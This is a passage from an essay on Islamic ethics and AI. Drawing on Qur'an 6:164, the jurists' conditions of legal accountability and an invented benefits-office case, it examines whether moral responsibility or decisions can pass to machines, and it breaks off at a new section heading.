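# Personal Accountability in Islamic Ethics and the Delegation of Moral Judgment to AI

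## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Islamic ethics holds every person answerable to God for his or her own acts. The best-known statement of this idea is the Qur'anic line that no bearer of burdens bears the burden of another (6:164). Muslim jurists add that only a being whom God has charged with religious duties can be answerable. In the last few years, Muslim writers have applied these two ideas to artificial intelligence, and some have concluded that people must not hand moral decisions to machines.

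Suppose a benefits office buys software to process claims for housing support. A woman who has just lost half her working hours applies. The software compares her form with bank and tax records, counts a loan from her brother as income, and sends her a refusal. No official ever opens the file. Who is accountable for the refusal?

The case is invented, but its elements are common. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists a declined credit card, denied bail and a donor organ given to another patient among the outputs of automated decision systems. He adds that the person affected often cannot know how the system reached its output, and that with machine learning the experts may not know either. Redress is also hard to get. Writing about digital products in general, Müller says claimants must identify the responsible legal entity, prove what it did, perhaps prove intent,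 and then find a court that will take the case.

To decide who is responsible in the benefits office case, we can consider the official who used to read such files, the manager who decided that nobody needed to read them, the firm that built the software, the ministry that paid for it, and the software itself, which issued the refusal.

### Accountability and the decision itself

Most writers on this subject hold that AI systems cannot be morally accountable. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation, argues that AI systems have no sentience, will or moral agency and are therefore tools, however sophisticated. Secular writers reach much the same conclusion without theology. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that a machine lacks the capacity to bear moral responsibility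 and that no sanction can mean anything to it. An AI strategy adviser who took part in that study doubted the point of punishing something you cannot rehabilitate. The study uses the term "accountability displacement" for blaming the system and so letting the responsible humans off. "The computer turned you down" is an everyday example. Radanliev's *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* likewise traces AI failures to human design choices and to the way organisations arrange accountability.

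All of this supports the accountability claim, which is that accountability cannot pass to a machine. A separate but related claim, the delegation claim, is that the decision itself may not be delegated to a machine.

The manager of the benefits office could fully accept the accountability claim and still let software refuse applications that nobody reads. She could sign the letters, hear the appeals, pay back whatever the office owes, and expect to answer to God for running it this way. Only the delegation claim gives grounds for telling her that an official must read the file.

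People can also object to letting software decide for reasons that have little to do with accountability. Susienka, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, considers people who receive a life sentence or lose insurance cover for a life-saving treatment, and argues that they deserve a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake for them. Susienka grants that part of the worry is about having an identifiable agent to hold accountable for mistakes, but thinks the deeper worry concerns our responsibility for one another. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, an essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that a computer that has never felt pain cannot grasp the full weight of the reasons against causing it, even if its decisions are no worse than ours. These may be good arguments for the delegation claim, but they do not rely on 6:164 or on any premise about burdens.

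Much of the writing moves from the accountability claim to the delegation claim without acknowledging the step. The most famous example is secular. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a page said to come from an internal IBM training in 1979. The page states that a computer can never be held accountable and therefore must never make a management decision, but it doesn't explain why the second claim follows from the first. The page's origin is also uncertain. Someone reportedly found it among their father's work papers, it was later destroyed in a flood, and IBM's archivists could not find a copy.

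Among Muslim writers, Razzaq and Razzaq (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Responsibility*, hold that moral agency, intention and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and therefore advise against fully delegating any morally consequential decision to them. Rehman and Khalid (2026), in *Conscience after Code*, argue that because AI cannot inherit moral authority, it must remain an assistant to human beings who act from conscience. Islamonweb's *AI and Morality in the Light of the Qur’an*, written for a general readership, discusses the Qur'anic link between knowledge and responsibility and expresses alarm at decisions by systems without heart or soul, but does not explicitly connect the two.

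Razzaq and Razzaq recommend two different things. The first is that technological decisions stay traceable to human agents. An office could meet that demand by keeping good records, even if nobody there read the files. The second is that systems affecting life and liberty stay under meaningful human oversight, with AI assisting judgment and never replacing it. The accountability claim directly supports the first recommendation. The second needs a further premise, for instance that nobody can properly answer for a judgment he did not make. Such a premise may well be available, but a writer has to state and defend it.

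The delegation question can be considered on its own, as the philosopher James Moor did in the same year as the IBM page. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) considers computers that are no longer just consulted on matters of human welfare but make the decisions themselves. He thinks evidence about how well they perform should count heavily in the answer.

### Burden, duty and law

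The Arabic word translated as "burden" in 6:164 is *wizr*, the load of sin that a person carries to God's judgment. It does not cover every harm one person causes another, so the verse does not rule out cases like that of the woman without housing support, who suffers from somebody else's mistake.

*Taklif* is God's charging a person with duties on which that person will be judged. A being under taklif is a *mukallaf*; among humans, this means a sane adult whom the message of Islam has reached. For criminal responsibility, Bahnassi (1982), in *Criminal Responsibility in Islamic Law*, requires the age of discretion and the ability to choose. Both concepts depend on *ahliyya*, or legal capacity, which is a person's fitness to hold rights and duties and to act with legal effect.

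Reinhart's *Islamic Law as Islamic Ethics* retells an example from al-Sarakhsi, an eleventh-century jurist, that illustrates these conditions. A young boy kills his father, on purpose and under no compulsion. The law sets a penalty for this act, but the boy does not incur it because at his age he lacks the capacity to take on consequences and duties. So a being can do a terrible thing, even wilfully in the everyday sense, without being accountable for it as an adult would be. The schools of law explain adult accountability differently. The Hanafis hold that every human being has from birth a bond with God that takes practical effect when reason matures, while Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists hold that revelation itself creates the duty by addressing people who can understand it. Reinhart finds that on either account morality belongs to human beings alone.

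*Fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence, the jurists' reasoning about what the law requires. The word originally meant understanding, and Reinhart stresses that jurists see themselves as discovering God's law rather than making it. They sort acts into five classes: obligatory, recommended, permitted, discouraged and forbidden. God punishes forbidden acts but not discouraged ones, though avoiding a discouraged act earns reward. The question of whether an office may let software refuse claims therefore has more possible answers than yes and no, and writers on AI are not always clear which they intend. Razzaq and Razzaq call autonomous weapons impermissible, but they write that Islamic reasoning "strongly discourages" handing over morally weighty decisions in general. It is unclear whether they mean the technical class of discouraged acts.

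Islamic ethics draws on several sources of unequal authority. The Qur'an comes first, as God's own word. The hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, come second, and Sunnis read them mainly in six standard collections. When these leave a question open, jurists turn to consensus, though they have never fully agreed on whose consensus counts, and to analogy. In the textbook analogy, jurists reason that the Qur'an forbids grape wine because it intoxicates, and so extend the ban to whisky. No revealed text mentions software, so rulings on AI depend heavily on analogy, where the hard part is choosing the feature that matters.

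By the end of the eleventh century Sunni jurists had formed four schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, each with its own way of handling the sources. Shi'i Muslims have their own schools and hadith collections. The jurists claimed less certainty for their conclusions than outsiders tend to assume. Al-Juwayni, another eleventh-century authority whom Reinhart cites, conceded that the conclusions of fiqh are only probable, but held that the duty to act on them is certain once a jurist has reached them properly.

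A *fatwa* is a qualified scholar's non-binding answer to a question of religious law, and the scholar who gives it is a *mufti*. A judge's ruling, by contrast, binds the parties to the case. The questions put to muftis can be very practical. *Damages in Islamic Law* (1998) deals with opinions that Maliki jurists gave in domestic disputes over the built environment, working from a maxim against inflicting harm. Institutions now issue fatwas too, including state offices such as Egypt's Dar al-Ifta and councils such as the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah, whose members deliberate and publish joint opinions. A joint opinion has more standing than a single mufti's but falls short of consensus in the classical sense.

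Most of the literature on Islam and AI consists of academic articles and institute papers, which have no authority beyond their arguments. AbuTaleb and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own paper, offering principles rather than definitive rulings and describing many of the issues as open.

### Guilt before God, liability before a court

"Who answers for the refusal?" is two questions, because Islamic law recognises two forums. In one, God judges the person with full knowledge of his actions and intentions, and in the other, a human judge settles what he owes to other people. *Apostasy as objective and depersonalized fact* (2003), a study of Egyptian court judgments, gives the classical reason for keeping them apart. Judges have no access to God's knowledge or to anyone's conscience and must rely on outward appearances, so they can never be sure that a ruling matches the facts or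 the intentions of those involved. As Reinhart describes it, a competent judge's ruling therefore settles the case and nobody may reverse it, even though it may be wrong.

Guilt belongs to the first forum. The second deals with *daman*, the duty to compensate for a loss, which can fall on someone who has not sinned. IslamWeb's *Damage and Damages* (2016), a short article on a popular Muslim website, quotes the Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama as saying he knew of no disagreement among jurists that whoever damages another's property must pay, intentionally or not, and whether or not the person is legally accountable.

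AbuTaleb and colleagues list the three combinations that classical jurists worked out:

- A person may be liable but not sinful. A guest trips and breaks a vase; he owes the price of it and has committed no sin.
- A person may be sinful but not liable. Someone spies on a neighbour, which the Qur'an forbids (49:12), and causes no loss that a court could put a figure on.
- A person may be both. Someone burns a rival's stock out of spite.

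All three could occur in the benefits office, assuming the withheld money counts as a loss that the law will compensate. An official who tested the software carefully and trusted it in good faith might owe compensation without being guilty. A manager who knew that it misread bank records and left it running would be both guilty and liable. If by luck it misread no records while she was in charge, she might be guilty of recklessness but owe no compensation.

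Secular theory has a similar division. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) gives strict and vicarious liability as cases where the law holds people liable regardless of their moral responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) distinguishes more senses of responsibility and warns against inferring one from another, since having caused a harm and having had a legal duty are each necessary for liability but neither establishes it. Finding out which manager was in charge of the software would therefore be only the first step in deciding whether that manager is responsible.

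Keeping the forums separate also exposes a gap in the argument that AI cannot be held accountable. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that an AI model can be neither the direct nor the indirect causer of a harm in Islamic law, because both categories belong only to a mukallaf, a legally accountable person. But Ibn Qudama's rule extends the duty to pay for damage even to someone who is not legally accountable, presumably a small child or a person without reason. If a child's breakages create a debt, the absence of taklif (legal accountability) explains why software cannot sin, but it cannot fully explain why software owes nothing.

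### Four ways AI enters a decision

The word "delegation" covers very different arrangements, and a verdict on one need not carry over to the next.

1. The system advises. It scores the woman's claim as doubtful, and an official reads the file and decides. Risk scores that a judge consults before granting bail work this way.
2. The system decides subject to approval. It drafts the refusal, and nothing goes out until an official signs. AbuTaleb and colleagues count human approval of this kind among the design choices by which people can constrain AI.
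3. The system decides under general supervision. Refusals go out on their own. A manager watches the totals, samples some files, hears complaints, and can change the settings or switch the software off.
4. The system acts alone over many steps. Somebody gives it a goal, such as clearing the backlog, and it requests records, writes to employers, closes claims and starts recovering past payments, choosing each step in the light of the last. Developers call such systems agents. Rehman and Khalid, drawing on a 2026 study by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, describe them as able to plan, use tools and act across sequences of tasks with less human prompting. They observe that the moral question then concerns a whole delegated process as well as single outputs.

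Under the first two arrangements, a person can judge each claim. Under the last two nobody can, though people may still be accountable for the whole. The rule that AI may assist judgment but not replace it clearly allows advice and excludes the agent that clears the backlog alone. It is harder to apply to drafted refusals that an official signs. An official who reads each draft against the file has made the decision, but one who signs three hundred an hour has approved every refusal and may not have judged any of them.

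## What does "no bearer of burdens bears another's" mean, and where does it stop?

The line about burdens comes from an argument with idolaters. In 6:164 God tells Muhammad to ask them whether he should look for another lord when God is the lord of everything. Muhammad is also to tell them that no soul earns except against itself, that no bearer of burdens bears another's, and that they will all return to God, who will settle their disagreements. Most authorities date the sura, or chapter, to the Meccan years, before the Muslims had their own state or courts. The thirteenth-century Maliki commentator al-Qurtubi reports in *الجامع لأحكام القرآن* (1964 edition) that scholars treat the whole sura as a foundation for arguing against idolaters and people who deny the resurrection.

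Some English translations of the verse are broader than others. The version in the Berkley Center's *Qur'an 6:164* makes each soul "responsible for its own actions", which is broad enough to include who ought to make a decision. WikiShia's *Verse 164 of Sura al-An'am*, a draft entry in a Shi'i encyclopaedia, stays closer to the Arabic, in which a soul "earns" only against itself. Al-Qurtubi, commenting on an earlier verse of the same sura, explains that verb as acting to gain a benefit or ward off a harm. The "earns" clause, which comes just before the one on burdens, is therefore about what people bring on themselves by acting. Neither clause deals with who may do a task for someone else.

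The same words about burdens occur in four other places, each time with something added:

- In 17:15 they follow the statement that whoever goes astray does so to his own loss, and God adds that He never punishes before sending a messenger.
- In 35:18 a soul weighed down by its load calls for help, and nobody carries any of it, not even a close relative.
- In 39:7 they come after a reminder that God has no need of anyone's belief.
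- In 53:38–39 they come from the scriptures of Moses and Abraham, and the next line adds that a person has only what he strives for.

The version in 35:18 is the strictest because it rules out voluntary help as well as bargains. Even a mother who would gladly take on her son's guilt cannot do it.

### The offer behind the verse

Commentators connect 6:164 with an offer attributed to the Meccan chief al-Walid ibn al-Mughira. According to Ibn 'Abbas, the Prophet's cousin and an early authority on the Qur'an, al-Walid used to urge people to follow his path and promise to carry their burdens. The Qur'an describes the same offer in 29:12 and calls the people who make it liars.

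Al-Tabari, who died in 923 and whose commentary preserves many early reports, gives a story about 53:33–34 that reverses al-Walid's role. Al-Walid had begun to follow Muhammad. An idolater scolded him for it and offered to take on God's punishment for him in return for some of his money. Al-Walid paid part of the price, then grew stingy about the rest. The two stories are hard to fit into one biography, but in both, someone thinks guilt can be transferred by agreement, like a debt.

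*One's Burden of Sin Cannot Be Borne By Another*, a passage from the modern commentary *Ma'arif ul-Qur'an*, rejects the chiefs' offer on two possible readings. If they meant that the sin itself would move to their account, they were wrong, because a sin goes on the record of the person who committed it, whatever anyone else says. If they meant that they would take only the punishment, the offer fails too. The commentary then warns Muslims not to expect the next world to work like this one, where a criminal can sometimes put his crime on someone else, particularly someone willing to accept it.

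Blaming their leaders doesn't help followers either. In 7:38–39, people in hell ask God to double the punishment of those who led them astray, and God replies that each will have double. Al-Qurtubi takes "each" to mean both leaders and followers. In his paraphrase, the leaders say their followers disbelieved and acted just as they did, and so deserve no lighter treatment.

Al-Tabari reads 6:164 mainly as telling the idolaters that God will punish them, and not the believers, for their sins. Other commentators read the verse as a response to an older Arab custom of holding a man liable for what his father, son or ally had done. A report in Abu Dawud's hadith collection supports them. In it, the Prophet meets a man with his son, tells the father that neither will answer for the other's crimes, and recites the line about burdens. The report seems to apply the rule to crimes in this world as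 well as to the Last Judgment.

These settings suggest three claims the line might deny. The first is that God or a court may punish an innocent person for what a guilty one did. The second is that a guilty person can get rid of his guilt by selling it, giving it away or blaming somebody else. The third is that a person can benefit from good deeds he did not do, but denying this requires 53:39, since 6:164 is about burdens, not rewards.

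The ban on passing off guilt is the part of the principle most relevant to arguments about AI. A manager who explains that "the system refused the claim" is trying to pass off her guilt as al-Walid's followers did, although they had his offer to bear theirs and she has no such offer.

### Blood money

The hardest case for the verse in ordinary law is the *'aqila*, the group that must pay when one of its members kills by accident, though the others had no part in the killing. In the standard report, two women of the tribe of Hudhayl fought, and one threw a stone that killed the other and her unborn child. The Prophet ruled that the killer's 'aqila owed the blood money for the dead woman. Most jurists define the 'aqila as the killer's male relatives on the father's side. The Hanafis extended it to men enrolled on the same military register, following a practice they traced to the caliph 'Umar.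 The members pay in instalments over three years.

Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, a theologian who died in 1210, records in his commentary on 17:15 that some early jurists refused to impose blood money on the 'aqila (the killer's relatives), because doing so would hold people to account for someone else's act. He answers that a person who kills by mistake is not culpable for the act, so his relatives cannot be sharing his guilt. In his view, God has placed a new duty on them, which arises when a relative kills by accident.

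This works if accidental killing involves no guilt, but Qur'an 4:92 suggests that it may involve some. Besides the blood money, the verse requires the killer to free a believing slave or, if he can't, to fast for two months in a row. It describes this as a form of repentance, which suggests that he did something wrong, perhaps by being careless. Even so, the law's division of the two duties fits the "no bearer of burdens" verse well, because the killer's relatives (the 'aqila) contribute money but he has to do the fasting himself. If he killed on purpose, the 'aqila pays nothing.

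Hanafi jurists have another explanation, on which the 'aqila hardly counts as an exception. They reason that a man grows careless because the backing of his 'aqila makes him feel strong. Its members should have supervised him, so they are paying for their own failure. That seems implausible for a cousin who lives far away, and a duty to help is probably the more natural explanation. The choice would matter to anyone who wanted to extend the rule, because a rule based on failure to supervise would apply to whoever was in a position to supervise, while one based on mutual help might apply to any group that can spread the cost.

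### The weeping family and the bankrupt

The best-known dispute over the verse took place among the Prophet's companions. When 'Umar, the second caliph, was dying of a stab wound, his friend Suhayb came in wailing. 'Umar rebuked him and quoted the Prophet as saying that the dead are punished for their family's lamentation. Ibn 'Abbas later mentioned this to 'A'isha, the Prophet's widow. She swore that the Prophet had never said this of a believer, only that God increases an unbeliever's punishment when his family weeps over him. She added that the Qur'an was enough for them, and quoted the verse that no bearer of burdens bears another's.

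In the version that *Ma'arif ul-Qur'an* retells, the report reaches her from 'Umar's son. She grants that he never lies but suggests that people sometimes mishear.

'A'isha used the verse to test whether a report could be right, even one from a source she trusted. Her own version of the saying doesn't obviously pass that test, since an unbeliever whose punishment grows because his relatives cry is also suffering for something they did.

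Most later jurists accepted 'Umar's report but narrowed its scope. Arabs before Islam sometimes left instructions for loud mourning after their deaths, and a common reading is that the report concerns these people, who suffer for their own instructions. Some jurists extended it to a man who knew that his family would wail and neglected to forbid it. Others, including al-Tabari, took "punishment" to mean the pain a dead person feels on hearing his family's grief, though no one holds him guilty. Jurists agreed that the report was about wailing, not shedding tears. These scholars all accepted 'A'isha's premise, and no defender of the report argued that God punishes an innocent person for his family's behaviour.

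Another report, in the collection of Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, looks even more like a transfer. The Prophet asks his companions who is bankrupt, and they suggest a man with no money or goods. He tells them that the bankrupt of his community is someone who arrives at the Resurrection with prayer, fasting and alms to his credit, but who has insulted one person, slandered another, taken a third's property and beaten or killed others. His victims receive his good deeds. If these run out before he has settled with everyone, some of the victims' sins are put on him, and he is thrown into the Fire.

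This seems to break the rule twice, since the victims are rid of sins they committed and the wrongdoer carries sins he did not. The Maliki jurist al-Maziri (d. 1141) replied that the man suffers because of his own wrongs. He owes his victims, and the sins he takes on match what he still owes, so he isn't an innocent person punished for other people's sins. This does less to explain how the victims lose some of their sins, and here al-Maziri appeals to God's wisdom and justice. Nobody in the story gets rid of a sin by choosing to. Only God transfers sins, as a way of settling a debt, and the transfer adds to the load of the person who did wrong.

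### Acts for the dead, and intercession

A woman told the Prophet that her mother had vowed to make the pilgrimage but had died before doing so. He asked whether she would have paid her mother's debt, and told her to pay the debt owed to God, since God had a stronger claim. In another report, he declined to lead the funeral prayer for a man who had died in debt until a companion, Abu Qatada, took on the debt. So a living person can discharge a dead person's debt, including one owed to God.

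These reports conflict more with 53:39, which says that a person has only what he strives for, than with 6:164. Some commentators tried to resolve the conflict by confining the verse to the peoples of Moses and Abraham, whose scriptures it comes from, and others by confining it to unbelievers. Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1328, offered a distinction that is easier to use. The verse denies that I own another person's striving, but not that he may do something for my benefit. Similarly, I have no claim on my neighbour's money, but he can still give me some. The schools broadly accept that prayer and charity help the dead, but they disagree over acts such as fasting and reciting the Qur'an on someone's behalf. Which duties, if any, a living person may hand over is a question about proxy acts and needs its own theory.

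Intercession raises a similar difficulty. Sunnis hold that the Prophet will plead for sinners in his community at the Judgment. Yet according to Islam21c's *Prophetic call to individual responsibility*, he told his daughter Fatima at the start of his mission that she could ask for whatever she wanted of his wealth, but that he could not protect her from the consequences of her deeds before God.

Scholars usually reconcile intercession with this verse by pointing out that God decides the outcome. The Qur'an allows intercession only by God's permission (2:255), and the intercessor asks for mercy, which God may refuse, without taking on the sinner's burden. The Mu'tazila, a theological school that emphasized divine justice, still thought this too generous and held that unrepentant grave sinners would not benefit from intercession. The Prophet's words to Fatima are a good guide to the rest of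 the law as well, because he offered her his wealth, which people can share.

### Trials that strike a whole community

In 8:25 God warns believers of a trial that will not strike only the wrongdoers among them. Verse 6:6 describes earlier generations whom God destroyed for their sins, which al-Qurtubi reads as a warning to the Meccans. Presumably not everyone in those generations was equally guilty. Rahman, a twentieth-century scholar of the Qur'an, finds that people are judged both individually and collectively.

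Jurists answer that people who could have opposed the wrong but kept quiet suffer for their own guilt in keeping quiet, while for people who could do nothing, the disaster is a hardship and not a penalty. 'A'isha reports the Prophet's prediction that the earth would swallow an army marching on the Ka'ba. She asked about the traders and others who were merely travelling with it. He replied that the earth would swallow them all, and that God would then raise them according to their intentions.

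Distinguishing suffering from punishment preserves the rule about guilt, but it relies on the resurrection to correct the injustice. A trader who dies alongside the soldiers has suffered a great deal because of other people, and the resurrection puts this right. A reader who does not believe in the resurrection may accept the distinction and still find the outcome unjust. Verse 6:164 does not rule out people suffering the effects of what others do.

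### Draz on individual responsibility

The Egyptian scholar Muhammad 'Abd Allah Draz (1894–1958) tried to draw a general theory from these texts in his study of Qur'anic ethics, which he wrote in French as a doctoral thesis at the Sorbonne. *An Egyptian Ethicist Muḥammad ʿAbd Allāh Drāz*, a journal article on his life and thought, cites the 2008 English translation, *The Moral World of the Qur'an*. Draz puts his chapter on responsibility between those on obligation and sanction.

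For Draz, responsibility involves two relations, one between a person and his acts and one between that person and whoever judges them. The judge may be God, other people or the person's own conscience, so Draz speaks of religious, social and moral responsibility. He holds that a person is responsible in the religious and moral senses only if the act was his own, he knew the rule, he meant to do what he did, and he was free. The line about burdens supports the condition that the act be his own. The statement later in 17:15 that God does not punish people before sending a messenger supports the condition that he knew the rule.

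Draz holds that people answer for more than what they do directly. Where one person seems to answer for another, he looks for something the first person did or failed to do, such as setting a bad example or leaving a wrong unopposed when he could have resisted it. This fits the Qur'anic statement that people who mislead others will carry some of those people's burdens (16:25, as translated in Quran.is' *Surah An-Nahl — Ayah 25*; compare 29:13), which bears directly on the duties of developers. Social responsibility follows looser rules, since a person may owe compensation for unintended harm.

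The account fits most of the cases above, including the family that failed to forbid wailing and the citizens who kept quiet. It fits the 'aqila less well, unless we accept the Hanafi view that the relatives were negligent. Otherwise they owe money without having done anything, and we have to say that they bear a cost but not responsibility in Draz's moral sense. Looking for each person's own contribution also has a practical limit. If twenty people in an office each made a small and reasonable choice, we could look at all twenty and find very little.

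### A rule about guilt

Medieval jurists argued over whether 6:164 restricts ordinary dealings. Some who followed al-Shafi'i held that if a man sells his neighbour's sheep without permission, the sale is void even if the neighbour approves afterwards. They cited the words "no soul earns except against itself" to argue that one person's act cannot take effect for another. Maliki jurists, who let the owner ratify the sale, replied that the verse is about reward and punishment, not the legal effects of transactions.

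The Maliki reading of the verse seems stronger. If the verse stopped one person's act from ever having consequences for another, it would rule out the 'aqila and make it hard to justify paying a dead man's debts. The opposite extreme, that the verse concerns only the next world, is hard to reconcile with what the Prophet told the father and son. This leaves a rule about guilt in both worlds. Nobody becomes guilty because of another person's sin or stops being guilty by finding someone, or something, to take his place.

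In the benefits office, then, the software firm can agree by contract to pay for every wrong refusal, and the ministry can cover the cost from taxes paid by people who have never heard of the program. Neither arrangement violates the verse. But if the manager knew that the program misread bank records, the contract cannot transfer her guilt to the firm, and a court may not punish the front-desk clerk in her place. The same would be true if an official had read every file.

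## Why do Muslim jurists say a machine cannot be accountable?

Under the rule that nobody bears another's burden, the manager of the benefits office cannot pass her guilt to the software. The rule does not settle whether the software could also be guilty, since one wrong can have several guilty parties, like the leaders and followers in 7:38–39. Jurists say it cannot, because guilt requires taklif, and they think no machine meets the conditions for taklif.

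### The conditions of taklif

Jurists word their lists differently, but the conditions usually come to reason, maturity, receipt of the message, the ability to comply, and choice.

The best-known text is a hadith that begins "the pen is lifted from three". The pen records people's deeds, and the three are the sleeper until he wakes, the child until he reaches puberty, and the insane person until he recovers his reason. In a report in Abu Dawud's collection, the caliph 'Umar ordered an insane woman stoned for adultery. 'Ali, the Prophet's cousin, told the people taking her away to turn back, then asked 'Umar whether he knew the saying. 'Umar said that he did, and let her go.

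Nobody in the story denies that she did it. The sleeper, the child and the insane person have little in common except that, for the time being, they cannot understand what God asks of them and act on it. Maturity matters mainly as a sign of that understanding. The jurist al-Amidi (d. 1233) explained that reason grows in a child gradually and out of sight, so the law uses puberty as a visible marker. For a child who shows no physical signs, most jurists set the age at fifteen lunar years, and Abu Hanifa set it a little later. On the usual view, a twelve-year-old who has not reached puberty is not yet held accountable, however well he reasons.

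The condition of ability rests on Qur'an 2:286, according to which God charges no soul beyond its capacity. The verb for "charges" comes from the same root as taklif. Jurists often apply the verse: someone who cannot stand prays sitting down, and someone who cannot afford the pilgrimage does not owe it. Theologians disagreed about whether God could demand the impossible. Many in the Ash'ari school, who held that nothing constrains God, said that He could, while the Mu'tazila said that it would be unjust. Either way, the verse limits what God asks of those He charges, but it does not imply that He charges every being that is able to obey.

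The condition that the message has arrived rests on Qur'an 17:15. Al-Ghazali (d. 1111) thought that hearing Muhammad's name was not enough to meet it. He considered people who had heard only slanders about Muhammad to be in the same position as people who had never heard of him, because nothing had reached them that would prompt an honest person to look further.

Jurists cite Quran 16:106 as evidence that accountability requires choice. The verse excuses a believer who renounces the faith under compulsion while his heart stays firm. But jurists agree that a man who kills an innocent person under threat of death has still sinned.

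### Two grades of capacity

Legal capacity, or *ahliyya*, is broader than *taklif* and comes in two grades. Ashaari, Subri and colleagues (2026) describe both in *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam*, a Malay-language review of recent juristic papers on AI. The capacity to hold rights and duties (*ahliyyat al-wujub*) belongs even to someone who cannot yet exercise them. The capacity to act (*ahliyyat al-ada'*) is the fitness to perform duties and make transactions with legal effect.

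A person can have rights and obligations before gaining the capacity to act, and can keep them after losing it. An unborn child can inherit, provided it is born alive, but owes nothing. A newborn can own property and owe debts. Most schools hold that the alms tax falls on an orphan's wealth and that the guardian must pay it, but the Hanafis excuse the child because they regard the tax as an act of worship. From about the age of seven, a child who understands buying and selling has a partial capacity to act. In Hanafi law, he can accept a gift on his own but cannot give his property away, and his sales depend on his guardian's approval. Full capacity to act comes with sane adulthood, and an adult who goes insane loses it but keeps his property and his debts.

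Jurists explain the lower grade by the *dhimma*, a notional account to which a person's rights and debts attach. The Hanafi bond with God is this dhimma. Neither a small child nor software is a mukallaf, but the child can owe for a vase he has broken because he has a dhimma and software does not.

### The conditions applied to AI

Jurists usually make the case against machine accountability briefly. Albada (2025), in *The Shariah Guidelines for Programmers and Users in the Artificial Intelligence System*, argues much as AbuTaleb and colleagues do that AI cannot be accountable because it lacks independent will and moral awareness. Ashaari and colleagues rely on Sitiris and Busari (2024), in *The Legal Capacity (Al-Ahliyyah) of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Jurisprudential Perspective*, to argue that AI has no capacity to act because it lacks self-awareness, intention and consent.

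Machines fail some of these conditions more clearly than others. Software never reaches puberty, but puberty matters as evidence of reason, so its absence proves little about a thing that was never a child. A language model may have the whole Qur'an in its training data and quote it accurately, but al-Ghazali's test requires a hearer whom the message could move to inquire. The ability to comply is the easiest condition for a machine to meet in part. The benefits software could refrain from refusing a claim, and although it cannot fast, Qur'an 2:286 would excuse a being from a duty it cannot perform.

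Most of the argument therefore depends on reason and choice, and writers deny these to machines on two different grounds.

Some jurists argue from function, saying that machines do not understand, deliberate or will. AhlulBayt News Agency's *Iranian Fiqh Delegation Takes Active Role in First Day* reports a version of this argument from a 2026 conference, where Hamid Derayati, who teaches at the Mashhad seminary, argued that intelligent systems cannot issue judgments because that takes intention and will. Better AI could weaken this argument, though probably only in part. The claim that machines cannot follow a rule, weigh evidence or explain a decision loses force when a machine does these things. The claim that they have no awareness or will is harder to test, because a system might behave like a careful official and still be aware of nothing. We cannot see into other people's minds either,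 but the law uses puberty as a marker of accountability in humans, and nobody has proposed an equivalent for software.

The other ground is that a machine has no soul. Rezaee, Saatchi and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility and Challenges of Achieving Strong Artificial Intelligence*, write that real life requires a soul and that only God can give one, citing Qur'an 17:85, where the spirit belongs to God's command. They compare this with the philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them, and say that what Searle found missing is what Islamic theology calls the soul. Searle would have disagreed, because he thought that brains produce understanding by biological means and that a machine with the same causal powers could have it too.

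Their paper defines strong AI as a machine with mental states such as consciousness and feeling, and concludes that it does not inherently conflict with the Qur'an, since humans would only be rearranging what God has made. But if understanding comes with a soul, and engineers cannot supply souls, it is unclear how anyone could build strong AI in this sense unless God gave it a soul.

The argument from the soul does not rest on performance, so no improvement in performance can weaken it, but it has other problems. Infants and insane people have souls but are not charged with religious obligations (taklif), so a soul could be at most one condition among several. Animals are living creatures too, and a hadith in Muslim's collection says that the hornless sheep will get its due from the horned one on the Day of Resurrection. The commentator al-Nawawi (d. 1277) explains that this is a settling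 of scores and does not mean that sheep are under taklif. Verse 17:85 ends with the statement that people have been given little knowledge, which makes it an awkward basis for certainty about what God would never give a soul. A jurist can still reply that he presumes things remain as they were until he has evidence of a change, and nobody has evidence that a computer has acquired a soul.

### The jinn

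Muslims hold that God has charged the jinn, as well as humans, with moral obligations (taklif), so it is wrong to summarize classical theology as limiting accountability to humans. Writers on AI often say that only humans can be accountable. Ashaari and colleagues describe taklif as basically limited to humans, and Reinhart ends his account of the schools with morality belonging to humans alone.

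The jinn are unseen beings whom God made from smokeless fire (55:15). According to 51:56, God created jinn and humans only to worship Him. In 6:130, He asks both on the Day of Judgment whether messengers came to them, and in sura 72 a group of jinn hear the Qur'an, believe it, and say that some jinn have submitted to God and others have gone astray. The Hanafi scholar al-Shibli (d. 1367) wrote a book on the rulings that concern them, including whether a human may marry one. Abu Hanifa is said to have held that obedient jinn are only spared the Fire, while most scholars thought that they also enter Paradise, but both sides took for granted that God judges jinn.

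So a machine cannot be ruled out just because it is not human, since the jinn have quite different bodies and origins and are still mukallaf. But Muslims know that the jinn are charged because revelation tells them so, and no revealed text addresses machines. This gives jurists another ground for denying that machines are accountable, and it seems to me the most secure, because they need not settle what consciousness is or where souls come from. Taklif begins with God's decision to charge a being. In 33:72, God offers the Trust, which many commentators understand as religious duty, to the heavens, the earth and the mountains. They decline it, and humankind takes it on.

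The argument that a machine cannot be accountable is stronger for some theologians than for others. The Mu'tazila held that reason by itself obliges a person to avoid wrongdoing, even before any messenger arrives, so a Mu'tazili would find it hard to exempt a machine that really had reason and freedom. For an Ash'ari, even a conscious machine would have no duties until God gave it some. Jurists extend rulings by analogy to things the texts never mention, such as whisky, but those rulings tell people how to act. The question of who will stand before God at the Judgment concerns the unseen, where jurists generally want a text rather than an analogy.

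### The Doha papers and Resolution 258

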